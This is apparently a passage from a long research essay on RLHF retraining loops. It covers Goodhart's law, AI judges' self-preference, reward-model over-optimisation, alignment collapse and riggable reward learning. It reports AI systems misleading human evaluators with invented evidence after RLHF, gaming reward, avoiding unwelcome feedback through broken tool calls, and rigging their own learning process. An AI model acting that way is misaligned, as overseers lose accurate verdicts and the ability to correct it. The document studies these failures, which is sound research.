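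But people can also prevent lock-in by trusting the AI less, without working out where its beliefs came from. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group, so a large N doesn't guarantee lock-in. The way the AI learns matters even more. If it averages its users' beliefs instead of adding up their evidence, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), and the product is λ₂. Lock-in then requires users to trust the AI's belief more than their own, however many users there are. A reward model that predicts the average verdict, as in Hardt's version of retraining, is arguably closer to this case. The example with 101 agents therefore shows how lock-in could happen but is weak evidence of how likely it is for a real model with millions of users.

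Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 agents, all using the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", the same model with access to the group's opinions. On all four topics tested, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion.

This is weak evidence about people, because the prompts made the result more likely. They described the authority as an expert and required the agents to take an unambiguous stance. The agents also received no outside evidence that could have corrected them.

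The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models. They arranged the concepts in users' messages into a tree and measured diversity by how distantly related two randomly chosen concepts were. The diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users.

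The researchers also checked whether the trend changed when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study, but the result for one switch weakened or reversed on some other measures. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

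Qiu and colleagues describe this as early evidence and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. A new version of a chatbot might change what people use it for without changing what they believe. Even if users' ideas did narrow, that wouldn't show that the remaining ideas were false or that users had become worse at judging the model's work.

### AI judges that share the model's standards

Developers often use AI judges in place of human overseers. Such a judge may share the assistant's standards before any contact with it, because both may have learned them from similar data. In the annotation experiment, GPT-4's labels agreed more with those of Llama, another company's model (0.62), than with those of unassisted people (0.47).

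The clearest evidence comes from tasks where a program can check the judge. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked twelve models whether pieces of code would pass tests. Most of the judges were more likely to pass failing code if they had written it. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models, though it was 97% accurate overall, so both error rates were small. The judges probably missed bugs in their own code because of the same misunderstandings that had caused them.

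When no program can check the answers, a judge's bias toward its own model family is easy to confuse with a correct opinion that the family's answers are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with four families of slightly older open models. The Qwen judge favoured Qwen's answers over the other families' by 16 percentage points, while the Yi judge seemed to have no bias, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers compared how different judges rated the same family's answers, every judge favoured its own family by between 3.4 and 8.4 points, even though no judge had written any of the answers it rated.

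Familiarity seems to explain much of this preference. On average, the judges assigned about twice as much probability to each word or word fragment in answers from their own family as in answers from other families. Adjusting for this predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides further support by removing style from the comparison. Ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared list, rather than prose. The judges' preference for their own selections disappeared when they didn't know who had made each one. It returned when the researchers added labels saying whose selection it was, even when the labels were false.

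Hiding the author's name still does little to reduce a judge's bias toward its own answers when it reads ordinary text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found similar preferences in models that handle images as well as text.

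Not every judge favours its own answers. Two Llama judges in Pombal and colleagues' study were harsher on their own medical answers than on other models'. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found self-preference in five of six judges but almost none in the sixth, Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges slightly favoured their own families, while a third marked its own family down by about 3 points. Developers therefore need to test the specific judge they use. In Pombal and colleagues' study, combining judges from five families by majority vote reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

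If the judge compares two outputs from the same assistant, a preference for the assistant's model family can't favour either one, but a preference for predictable text favours whichever is more typical of the judge's family. Retraining on these judgments would gradually make the assistant more typical of that family too. With a fixed judge, this acts like the lasting bias c in the linear model. If the developer also rebuilds the judge from each new assistant, which text is predictable to the judge changes along with the assistant, and the effect is closer to b.

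Shared mistakes can do more harm than shared taste. Suppose 20% of an assistant's code changes contain a bug, and half of those bugs come from a misunderstanding that the judge shares. The judge catches 60% of the other bugs, none of the shared ones, and never rejects good code, so it approves 94% of changes. Retraining then cuts the other bugs from 10% of changes to 1%. The judge now approves 99.4% of changes, but 11% of all changes contain a bug, and the judge catches only about 1 in 18 of those. The judge's standards and effort haven't changed, and a second judge with the same misunderstanding wouldn't find the shared bugs either.

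## How does this failure relate to Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people try hard to raise it. In the usual case, the measure stays the same while the model moves away from the goal, so it earns high scores that its overseers disagree with. In a retraining loop, the measure changes too, because each round refits it to overseers' verdicts that the model has influenced. Scores and verdicts then agree again, but the verdicts may be as far from true quality as before, or further.

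### Four ways for a measure to fail

In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a discussion of British monetary policy, roughly that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control things (Lambert quotes the original wording). The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later.

In RLHF, the measure is the reward model's score. Lambert describes *over-optimisation*, in which the score typically keeps rising during training while the usefulness of the outputs peaks and then declines. This differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised assistant does get better at earning a high score, but the score is an imperfect measure of usefulness.

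Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants:

- *Regressional*: the measure combines quality with some error, so choosing the highest scores partly means choosing the largest errors. The example in *Embedded Agency* (2019) is drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest player is probably not the best.
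- *Extremal*: the measure tracks quality among ordinary outputs but not among extreme ones. Comments might be a sign of good code until an assistant starts writing ten lines of comments for every line of code.
- *Causal*: the measure and quality go together without the measure causing the quality. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may therefore learn to favour length, and training against it then makes answers longer without making them more informative.
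- *Adversarial*: someone deliberately games the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this variant out because its models weren't capable of such strategies, and warned that its findings might not hold for models that were.

How much harm this does depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose that quality and error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and the score is their sum. Outputs that score 4 points above average are then typically 2 points better than average. Picking outputs with higher scores still improves quality, but by only half the increase in score. But if the errors are usually small and occasionally enormous, an output that scores 20 points above average almost certainly scored that high because of an enormous error, and its quality is probably unremarkable.

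El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimizing a measure too far depends on how common very large discrepancies are between the measure and the goal. They call the law *weak* when this over-optimization is merely useless and *strong* when it is harmful.

### The measure can move as well

A reward model's score for an output can be wrong because the model mispredicts the overseer's verdict, or because it correctly predicts a verdict that is wrong. Retraining on fresh verdicts corrects the mispredictions but not the overseer's mistakes.

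The careful code reviewer from the earlier examples shows the difference. Suppose the developer first trains the assistant against a fixed reward model, and the assistant learns tricks that raise its score without fooling the reviewer. The developer then retrains for many rounds as the reviewer grows complacent.

| Stage | Approval rate the reward model predicts | Reviewer's actual approval rate | Good changes |
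|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82% | 82% | 80% |
| After training against a fixed reward model | 95% | 82% | 80% |
| After many rounds of retraining | 97% | 97% | 80% |

The second row shows the familiar Goodhart effect. A developer can detect it by asking the reviewer to judge some new outputs and comparing the verdicts with the scores, which differ by 13 points. In the third row, the same test finds no difference, even though approval exceeds quality by 17 points.

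This failure fits Goodhart's original wording if the measure is the reviewer's approval, since approval used to go together with quality and no longer does. It fits the four variants less well, because they mostly concern what happens when someone selects or modifies outputs to score well on a given measure. In this example, the share of good changes stayed the same, and approval stopped tracking quality because the reviewer started judging differently. The causal variant comes closest, because deploying the assistant interfered with the process that produces approvals.

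The distinction affects which remedies work. Developers commonly limit over-optimisation by stopping training early, penalising the assistant for moving far from its starting point, or combining several reward models. These methods stop an assistant from exploiting the quirks of a particular reward model, but they don't make a complacent reviewer check more carefully.

### What repeated rounds correct

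*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* directly tests whether repeated retraining cures over-optimisation. The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human overseers. In each of four rounds, this model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on these comparisons and trained a small language model against the smaller reward model.

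Retraining helped a good deal. In the first round, the overseer's scores collapsed to below zero once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point, but by the fourth round they stayed positive at that distance. The small reward model's scores also came closer to the overseer's. However, the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained under every design the researchers tried.

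Two choices made the biggest difference. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was safer than continuing from the latest version. In the runs that continued from the latest version, the model over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover, with its average score staying at or below zero in rounds three and four. By then its outputs had lost much of their variety, so later training had few alternatives to reinforce.

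This is good evidence that retraining corrects a reward model's mistakes about an overseer who stays the same. It isn't evidence about an overseer who changes, because the overseer here was a fixed model that couldn't tire or pick up new standards. Its scores also served as the measure of true quality, so the experiment couldn't show any gap between scores and quality.

Even in this favourable setting, average scores overstated how closely the small reward model agreed with the overseer. Their full score distributions diverged again as the language model moved far from its starting point.

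### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

The best-known experiment on the other gap, between verdicts and quality, is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF without telling them which were which. In one task, 35 experienced readers saw a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. In the other, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

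RLHF raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. People's judgements got worse in all three set-ups:

| Task | People's error rate before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs approved before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
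| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. The outputs had become harder to judge after RLHF. Wrong answers came with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments, and wrong programs were more tangled but passed the simple tests that people tended to write. Less effort doesn't explain the change, because the readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on each program afterwards (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

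Wen and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law. It is the ordinary kind, in which the outputs changed and people judged them as well as they could. The experiment covered only one round. If a developer had then retrained the reward model on these later verdicts, the model would have learned to predict approval for many of the wrong outputs. Its scores would then have matched people's verdicts better without measuring quality any more accurately.

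Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training set-up for the question-answering task. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. It therefore could not determine whether an answer was correct and could reward only how convincing the argument sounded.

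When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages and switched to a newer language model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues, whose paper had not mentioned the limited information, told them it was deliberate, because real overseers often can't check everything either.

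Chandna and colleagues' criticism leaves some questions open. They reran only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions. This may have encouraged dense programs, but they didn't retrain that model. They also accept that training on feedback from users, rather than paid annotators, has led to misleading behaviour in real products.

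The question-answering figures are therefore weak evidence about how often normal RLHF misleads people. The programming figures have held up better, but the programming model trained on whether its programs passed two simple tests, not on human judgments. The researchers chose those tests to imitate how people check code.

The comparison between the two reruns is the most useful result for retraining loops. Both reruns used the same newer model and differed only in whether the models could see the passages, and this difference determined whether training improved accuracy. This suggests that whether RLHF improves an assistant's work depends heavily on whether the reward can vary with quality at all.

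### A loop that fails although every verdict is right

A loop can also settle on poor outputs when the overseer makes no mistakes. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, proved this for a very simple reward model. The following example applies their result to code changes with two features: the amount of error handling, h, and the amount of testing, t. A change is best when both are 2.5, and its quality is

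q = 10 × exp(−0.2 × [(h − 2.5)² + (t − 2.5)²])

The highest possible quality is 10, and both too little and too much of either feature lower it. The reward model predicts a score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. Each round then has three steps:

1. The assistant produces the change with the highest predicted score, minus a cost of 0.05 × (h² + t²). The cost stands in for the usual penalty on moving far from the starting model. The best choice is to make each feature ten times its weight.
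2. The overseer reports the change's true quality.
3. The developer corrects each weight by 0.01 × (true quality − predicted score) × the amount of that feature in the change.

Suppose the first reward model has a weight of 0.1 on error handling and none on tests. The assistant then writes one unit of error handling and no tests. Since t is zero, step 3 never changes the weight on tests, so the assistant never writes any.

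| Round | Error handling | Predicted score | True quality, as the overseer reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 0.28 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 0.64 | 2.86 |
| 7 | 3.62 | 1.31 | 2.23 |
| 10 | 4.11 | 1.69 | 1.71 |
| Settled | 4.12 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

The predicted score of the assistant's output is 0.1h², so the loop settles where this equals the true quality, at h ≈ 4.12, where both are about 1.70. The reward model then scores the assistant's output exactly correctly, and retraining changes nothing. Yet quality is about 40% lower than in round 5 and less than a fifth of the maximum possible.

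In this case, the reward model underrates every output until the loop settles, so the usual warning sign of a Goodhart effect, a score higher than the verdict, never appears. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse and explain it mainly as the assistant exploiting outputs that the reward model overrates. Here, though, each correction raises the weight on error handling, so the assistant writes more of it, even after adding more has become harmful.

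At the stable point, the reward model scores the current output correctly but is wrong about nearly every other output. It predicts that another unit of error handling would raise the score by 0.41, but quality would fall by almost 1. It predicts no benefit from adding one unit of tests, which would raise quality from 1.7 to 3.8. It would give the ideal change a score of 1.03, lower than the current output's score, although the overseer would rate it 10. These errors don't show up in the data because the assistant never produces those outputs.

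The proposition holds for any starting weights, provided that the correction steps are small enough and quality is high enough early on. The assistant keeps the exact mix of features that the first reward model favours and ends up with more of it than is best. Each starting mix therefore leads to a different stable point, and the data provide no basis for preferring one over another.

Besides lacking data on alternatives, this reward model can't represent a feature that is good only up to a point. A more flexible reward model could learn when to stop adding error handling, but without any examples of tests, the loop could reach a quality of at most 2.87. If the simple reward model started with equal weights on both features and the developer used smaller correction steps, the loop would settle at a quality of about 3.4. Getting close to 10 takes both a reward model that can represent quality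 and data on changes that include tests.

### The term that ordinary training leaves out

Gauthier and colleagues trace the failure to a missing term in the assistant's training. Let θ be the assistant's parameters and φ the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the assistant's average score, minus the penalty for moving away from its starting point. When the developer retrains the reward model on verdicts about the assistant's outputs, its new parameters depend on the assistant, so call them φ*(θ). What the assistant will earn after this retraining is

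F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

Changing the assistant affects F directly, through its outputs, and indirectly, through the reward model that results from them. By the chain rule:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ)

Ordinary training follows the first term. Standard repeated RLHF drops the second, the *steering term*, because it treats the reward model as fixed while it trains the assistant. In game theory, F would be the leader's objective in a *Stackelberg game*, where the leader moves first and takes the other player's response into account.

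With an honest overseer, an assistant that takes account of its effect on the reward model can end up improving true quality rather than manipulating the reward model. If retraining always makes the reward model right about the assistant's actual output, then the score after retraining is the overseer's verdict. An assistant that maximises this later score therefore maximises true quality, apart from the penalty. In the example, it would write almost exactly 2.5 units of each feature.

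For a single output, Gauthier and colleagues show that the steering term works like a bonus or fine on top of the current score. Its size depends on how much training on that output would change the reward model, and whether that change would raise or lower the assistant's average score. Calculating this exactly is impractical for a large model, so they simplify it to

−(predicted score − true quality) × S

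where S measures how easily training on an output changes that output's own score. The correction penalises overrated outputs and favours underrated ones. In the worked example, it would push the assistant towards less error handling and more tests, even at the stable point. Although the prediction for the current output is exactly right there, the predictions for slightly different outputs are not.

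But this version requires the true quality of outputs that the assistant is only considering, which the loop lacks. A developer who had that information could train on it directly. Gauthier and colleagues therefore also propose a *lookahead* version that needs no extra verdicts. It compares an output's scores from the latest two reward models. If the score has fallen, the output was probably overrated, so the correction penalises it.

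The lookahead version might keep a loop from reaching a bad stable point, but it can't get the loop out of one. At a stable point, the latest two reward models are identical, so the correction is zero for every output. Real training is noisy, so the two models would never match exactly, but the difference between them would be mostly noise.

### Small tests of the correction

Gauthier and colleagues first tested the version that uses true quality on an artificial problem with ten features and a small neural network as the reward model. Under standard training, the outputs first moved towards the ideal and then drifted away, but with the correction they ended close to it.

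Standard training didn't always fail. Using a larger reward model or keeping all earlier data largely eliminated the problem. Keeping the latest 500 examples instead of the latest 50 didn't reliably help. The benefit of keeping all the data is consistent with the results on repeated RLHF rounds. The outputs in this experiment also varied slightly at random, but this wasn't enough to prevent the failure when the reward model was small.

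The math behind the steering term assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, the same condition that guarantees convergence in the basic theory of retraining. This assumption failed at all 81 points in training where the researchers checked it. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as a more exact one, so the method may work even where the proof doesn't apply.

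The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, for 500 rounds with one prompt each. In each round, the assistant wrote eight short answers and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. A frozen copy of the original model acted as overseer and rated answers by the probability it assigned to their wording. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared how the resulting assistants answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, many of which invite common misconceptions.

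| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the overseer's preferences vs. standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| Lookahead correction vs. standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |
| Correction using the overseer's preferences vs. lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 66% |

The 63% is well beyond chance, but the comparison isn't quite fair. In each round, the corrected assistant used the overseer's opinion of all eight answers, while standard training used only the overseer's opinion of the answer the assistant had already chosen. Some of the gain may come simply from the extra feedback.

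The lookahead test is fairer, but its result is much weaker. Its win rate is 52.5% if ties count as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test for improvement, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Training also used only one random seed, so another run might give a different result.

It is also unclear why the corrected assistants did better. The overseer rewarded only wording that was probable under the original model, not truthfulness, so the correction may have helped by keeping the assistant closer to that model. Comparing all three assistants with the original model would help test this. Some of the wins may also come from caution, because the judge's instructions penalised confident false statements. When a question described the United Arab Emirates and asked for the rest of the name "United...", the standard assistant answered correctly, while the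 one trained with the overseer's preferences said it had no information about such a country.

### Honest verdicts compared with complacent and absorbed ones

In the worked example, the overseer checks as much as before and keeps its own standards. If the assistant's output became worse, the overseer's score would fall by exactly the right amount. The feedback is therefore informative about any change in the outputs the overseer sees, and the problem is that the overseer never sees the better ones.

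| Why the loop settles | Verdicts on current outputs | Likely verdict on a much better output |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer checks less | Unreliable | Approval, as for most worse ones |
| The overseer has absorbed the assistant's standards | Consistent but skewed | Possibly a low score, because it looks unfamiliar |
| The overseer sees only what the assistant produces | Correct | A much higher score |

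More varied outputs are therefore a promising remedy only when the overseer still judges well. In the example, the overseer would give a single change with both features at 2.5 a score of 10, and the developer would immediately know that the reward model was badly wrong. A complacent reviewer would approve that change along with nearly everything else. A reviewer who had come to see tests as clutter might even give it a low score, and training on that score would make the assistant less likely to write tests.

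The steering correction has the same limitation, because Gauthier and colleagues assume that the overseer's standards stay fixed. If the assistant can also change the overseer, taking full account of its influence gives it a reason to make approval easier to get. Adding back the missing term would then make the failure worse, just as aiming for the performative optimum can.

The three causes can also follow one another. If an assistant never writes tests, its reviewers spend months judging code without them. At first, the reviewers would have recognised a well-tested change as much better, and one such example could have corrected the loop. If they come to see untested code as normal, the same example may no longer help.

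## What is lost when no uninfluenced judgement remains?

Reviewers who now accept untested code may have changed their standards because of the assistant or for some other reason. To find out which, a developer would have to know how the same reviewers would judge the same code if the assistant had never influenced them. Those hypothetical judgements are the *uninfluenced baseline*. Nobody can record them once the assistant is in use, so the developer has to estimate them, which gets harder as more people use the assistant for longer.

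### Drift relative to what?

Comparing verdicts from before and after the assistant's release doesn't measure its influence, because standards also change for other reasons. Suppose reviewers used to reject 60% of changes that came without tests, and after two years with the assistant they reject 40%. If a move to faster releases would have brought the figure down to 42% anyway, the assistant lowered it by 2 points. If a new company policy would otherwise have raised it to 80%, the assistant lowered it by 40 points. The recorded fall is 20 points in both cases.

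In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) define an AI system as influencing a person if the person's evaluations develop differently than they would have if the system had always done nothing. They acknowledge that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice. For a coding assistant, it could mean no AI at all, the previous version or a competitor's product, and each gives a different baseline.

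*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that chatting with an AI made people's decisions converge, by 0.24 standard deviations with GPT-5.2 and 0.18 with GPT-4o. The experiment could measure this only because it had a control group for comparison.

Without a control group, a developer can sometimes use the loop's history. In the linear model, the average score is s + bf, where s = aq + c is the part that doesn't depend on the deployed model. Hardt shows that three successive versions are enough to find s and b. Suppose they predict scores of 0.12, 0.204 and 0.2628 for the same code change. The differences are 0.084 and 0.0588, and dividing the second by the first gives b = 0.7. Then s = 0.204 − 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.12.

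At a stable point, the versions are identical, so the same calculation divides zero by zero. A settled score of 0.4 could mean that reviewers judge entirely for themselves (s = 0.4, b = 0) or that nine-tenths of the score is an echo (s = 0.04, b = 0.9). Once the loop has settled, we can't tell from its records which is true.

The calculation also assumes that s stays the same. If a new policy had raised s from 0.12 to 0.14 just before the last round, the third prediction would have been 0.2828. The developer would then have estimated b at 0.94 and s at 0.09, so the reviewers' own assessment would have appeared to fall when it had actually risen.

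Even a correct estimate of s describes only what today's reviewers would say if the model's prediction didn't sway them. If months of using the assistant have changed their taste, as the biased network changed the initial answers of Glickman and Sharot's participants, s already includes that change.

### Three ways to lose the baseline

A developer might estimate the baseline from old verdicts, from people who haven't used the assistant, or from reviewers who try to set aside what they have picked up from it.

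Old verdicts have the lasting advantage that a later model can't have affected them, but they concern old outputs. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly retrained its social chatbots using annotators' comparisons of replies. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with the annotators on 72.5% of comparisons in the September batch, but on only 56–58% in batches from the next three months. When annotators judged replies during live conversations, agreement fell from 61% to about 50%, no better than chance.

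The replies had probably changed more than the annotators' standards. Meta kept its annotation guidelines nearly constant. A later reward model trained on all four batches of the first kind scored between 73% and 76% on each, so old and new verdicts didn't obviously conflict. But a flexible reward model could learn one standard for older kinds of reply and another for newer ones, so this isn't proof.

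Collecting more verdicts on old outputs doesn't solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to an early model's outputs gives an *inconsistent* estimate for a later model, so the error may remain however much data the developer has. The paper's remedy is to retrain the reward model with more weight on the old examples that the later model is more likely to produce. This works less well the more the outputs have changed. If only one of 1,000 old verdicts concerns code that runs several tasks at once, but such code makes up 30% of the later model's work, that one verdict must receive 30% of the total weight.

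The usual response is to collect new judgements from reviewers. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) notes that preferences may change through prolonged interaction with a system, and that a fixed reward model then recovers only if the developer retrains it on new preferences. But the retrained model will follow the reviewers' new standards whether those standards changed because the reviewers learned something or because they were misled.

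Judgements from people who had never used the assistant would avoid this, but such people are becoming harder to find. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran into a related problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. It paid 57 developers to work on tasks they chose themselves and randomly ruled out AI for some of the tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was ruled out. METR concluded that its data did not reliably measure the speed-up. Lower pay than in an earlier study ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably contributed.

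A company that wants code reviews done without AI could meet the same reluctance. The reviewers who agreed to work without it might be those who valued it least, and their standards could already have differed from other reviewers'. Taking AI away for one task also doesn't remove what someone has absorbed from months of using it. Even people who avoid AI tools encounter their output. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety evaluations, warns that AI in search engines and online content can reach control groups that are supposed to work without it.

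Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno extend their argument about filtering out AI text to the other usual remedies for *model collapse*, in which models trained on other models' output lose information about the original human data. Preserving data from before AI or commissioning new work from people can also keep a dataset free of AI text, but neither can make the behaviour behind the data independent of AI again. Someone who writes every word unaided may still have formed their opinions with an AI's help.

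This is a strong argument against relying on filtering or newly commissioned data, but a weaker one against relying on old data, which remain independent even though they cover too little. Exposure also varies, and someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays may still have an independent opinion about error handling.

The remaining option is to ask exposed reviewers to judge as they did before. They would have to remember their earlier standard and know which of their views came from the assistant. The experiments on biased algorithms and swapped choices suggest that people are poor at this. Reviewers may also not think they have lost anything. A lost skill can come back with practice, but someone who now believes that tests are clutter has no obvious reason to change their mind when the assistant is gone.

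### Learning processes that can be rigged

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define precisely what it means for feedback to be independent of the system that learns from it. They consider an AI agent that is still learning its goal while it pursues it. The goal is a reward function, R, and the *learning process* gives the probability of each possible R after any history h of actions and observations. Two properties matter:

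- The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine the goal (or its probabilities), and the agent's actions only help it discover those facts. Formally, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where the sum runs over the possible worlds μ.
- The process is *unriggable* if the average of the reward functions that the agent might end up with is the same whatever the agent does. Otherwise it is *riggable*.

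Their running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Being a banker is worth 10 if "banker" is the answer, and being a doctor is worth 1 if "doctor" is. Whether the child can influence the goal depends on what the parents would say:

| What the child knows about the parents | Learning process |
|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
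| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the second row, the chance of hearing "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks. But if the parents disagree, the right career depends on whom the child asks, so no fact about the world determines it. In the third row, the child can choose the goal by choosing the parent.

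If asking the mother loses the child one point, asking the father is better by one point whichever career is right. The child still asks the mother, because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 point as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues proved that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions leads to this kind of waste, where the best policy is certain to score worse than an available alternative by every reward function the agent might learn.

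Another simulation involved a child whose parents would both say "doctor", and the agent learned not to ask them. By staying undecided, it could credit itself with half the banker's reward, for an apparent score of 4.9, although its score by the correct standard was −0.1. Cursor's model similarly avoided unwelcome feedback by making broken tool calls.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game, and the agent's goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to reverse its goal, so that it wants the side it plays to lose. Either way, white and black each have a 50% chance of being the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse its goal, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

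Another theorem shows that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. The best behaviour is then the same for both processes, so this equivalence doesn't make the chess player's behaviour any more sensible.

A retraining loop with exposed reviewers is generally riggable, and therefore influenceable. In the linear model, if b is above zero, deploying a model with different predictions changes the expected feedback, and so what the next reward model learns. If the influence were equally likely to push scores up or down, the average could stay the same, and the process would then be unriggable but still influenceable.

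The comparison is limited because Armstrong and colleagues' agent plans ahead and manipulates the process when it benefits from doing so. Ordinary retraining leaves out the steering term, so the assistant has no direct incentive to do this within a round. But a developer who tries several versions over months and keeps the one with the highest approval rate is selecting for influence on reviewers as well as for good code.

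Armstrong and colleagues suggest making any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the goal through a counterfactual. If an agent's goal is whatever someone *will* write and put in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the message itself. If its goal is what that person *would have* written had nobody switched the agent on, writing the message itself achieves nothing. For a retraining loop, this amounts to training on the verdicts overseers would have given without the model's influence, instead of their actual verdicts.

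According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), such a design requires the agent to predict what the feedback would have been under a fixed, safe policy. The agent can learn this only if the causes of feedback are stable and work the same way in the real and hypothetical cases. An alternative is to treat people's true goal as a fixed unknown and their feedback as evidence about it. But then the designer has to specify in advance how feedback relates to the goal, including feedback that the agent has corrupted, because nobody can observe the goal to check that relationship.

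Both designs may also make the agent ignore a genuine correction. If reviewers discover a security problem only because the assistant's code exposed it, a system trained on what they would have said without the assistant will disregard the discovery. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. A developer therefore can't easily protect the system fully from influence and remain free to correct it later.

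### Which version of a person's wishes should count?

Overseers sometimes express what they want, and an AI system may also change what they want. In Carroll and colleagues' framework, how a person rates each action is determined by their *cognitive state*, which covers their preferences, beliefs, mood and anything else that affects their evaluations. The AI's actions can change that state.

For example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at 100. Over three steps, showing them every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone earns 30. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him.

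Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose ratings to use:

| Ratings that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end, looking back | Earlier objections don't count at all |
| The person's at the start | The system may prevent legitimate changes of mind |
| Those the person would have held over time without the AI | The AI can't help people improve their views |
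| The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they change | Often little is allowed beyond doing nothing |
| The person's at each moment, with the AI looking only one step ahead | Immediate influence, such as clickbait, can still pay, and the AI is less capable |
| Those of one version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose that version |
| Every version's, with action only if none prefers inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

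A system that uses people's starting ratings can still lead them to change those ratings. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to become a poet, but living as a poet would make him dislike being one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there, even though he is now unhappy with it.

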